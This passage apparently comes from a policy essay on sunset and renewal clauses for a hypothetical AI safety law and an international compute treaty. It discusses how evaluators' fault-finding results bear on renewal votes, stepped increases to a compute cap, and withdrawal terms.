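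Ten models are a small sample. If one in five models still had serious faults, evaluators would find at most one faulty model in ten about 38% of the time, so the law could easily end by luck. That risk is tolerable only because evaluators keep working after the law ends, and legislators can pass a new one if the faults return.

*Safety evidence has not improved.* The evaluators again find 19 of 20 planted faults, but now five of the ten models have serious faults. They find three of those after day 14, the last on day 66, after the 60-day wait has ended. The agency lengthens the wait to 66 days and meets its burden of proof. In November both houses vote to renew the law until 31 December 2029. The agency must make its case again the following October, using only evidence from the new year.

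Legislators shouldn't treat that November vote as a formality, because a lack of progress may mean either that the danger remains, which counts for the law, or that waiting doesn't help, which counts against it. Proportionality requires them to ask at every renewal what developers did with the time. If developers repaired four of the five models before using them for research, the wait kept four faulty models from helping to build their successors. If they repaired none, the wait only postponed the problem, and the legislature needs a different remedy.

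The agency might also argue for renewal on the grounds that AI is destroying jobs. Job losses may be a good reason for some law, but they aren't the danger stated in this one, so legislators who agree should have to pass a new law and defend it openly.

### The compute treaty and the permanent authority

The compute treaty needs its own version of these clauses. Its members could reaffirm it every three years, and a state that did not would drop out. Before signing, they would have to agree on what counted as evidence of safety. The treaty should come into force only once both the United States and China have ratified it.

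Ending the treaty suddenly would be more dangerous than ending the national law suddenly, because every member would be free to race on the same day. The cap could instead rise in steps after the term ended. If it tripled every six months, it would go from 10²⁴ to about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years. Members could vote to stop the increases if evaluators found new dangers. A state that wanted to leave earlier could give a year's notice and keep admitting inspectors until the year ended. It might use that year to prepare for a race, but the others would see it buying chips and have time to respond.

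A permanent pacing authority could state a danger, publish a trigger and let a court hear appeals. None of this would limit how long its power lasted, because neither evidence nor a vote could end it. If drafters gave it a fixed term, or let a later majority refuse to renew it, it would no longer be permanent.
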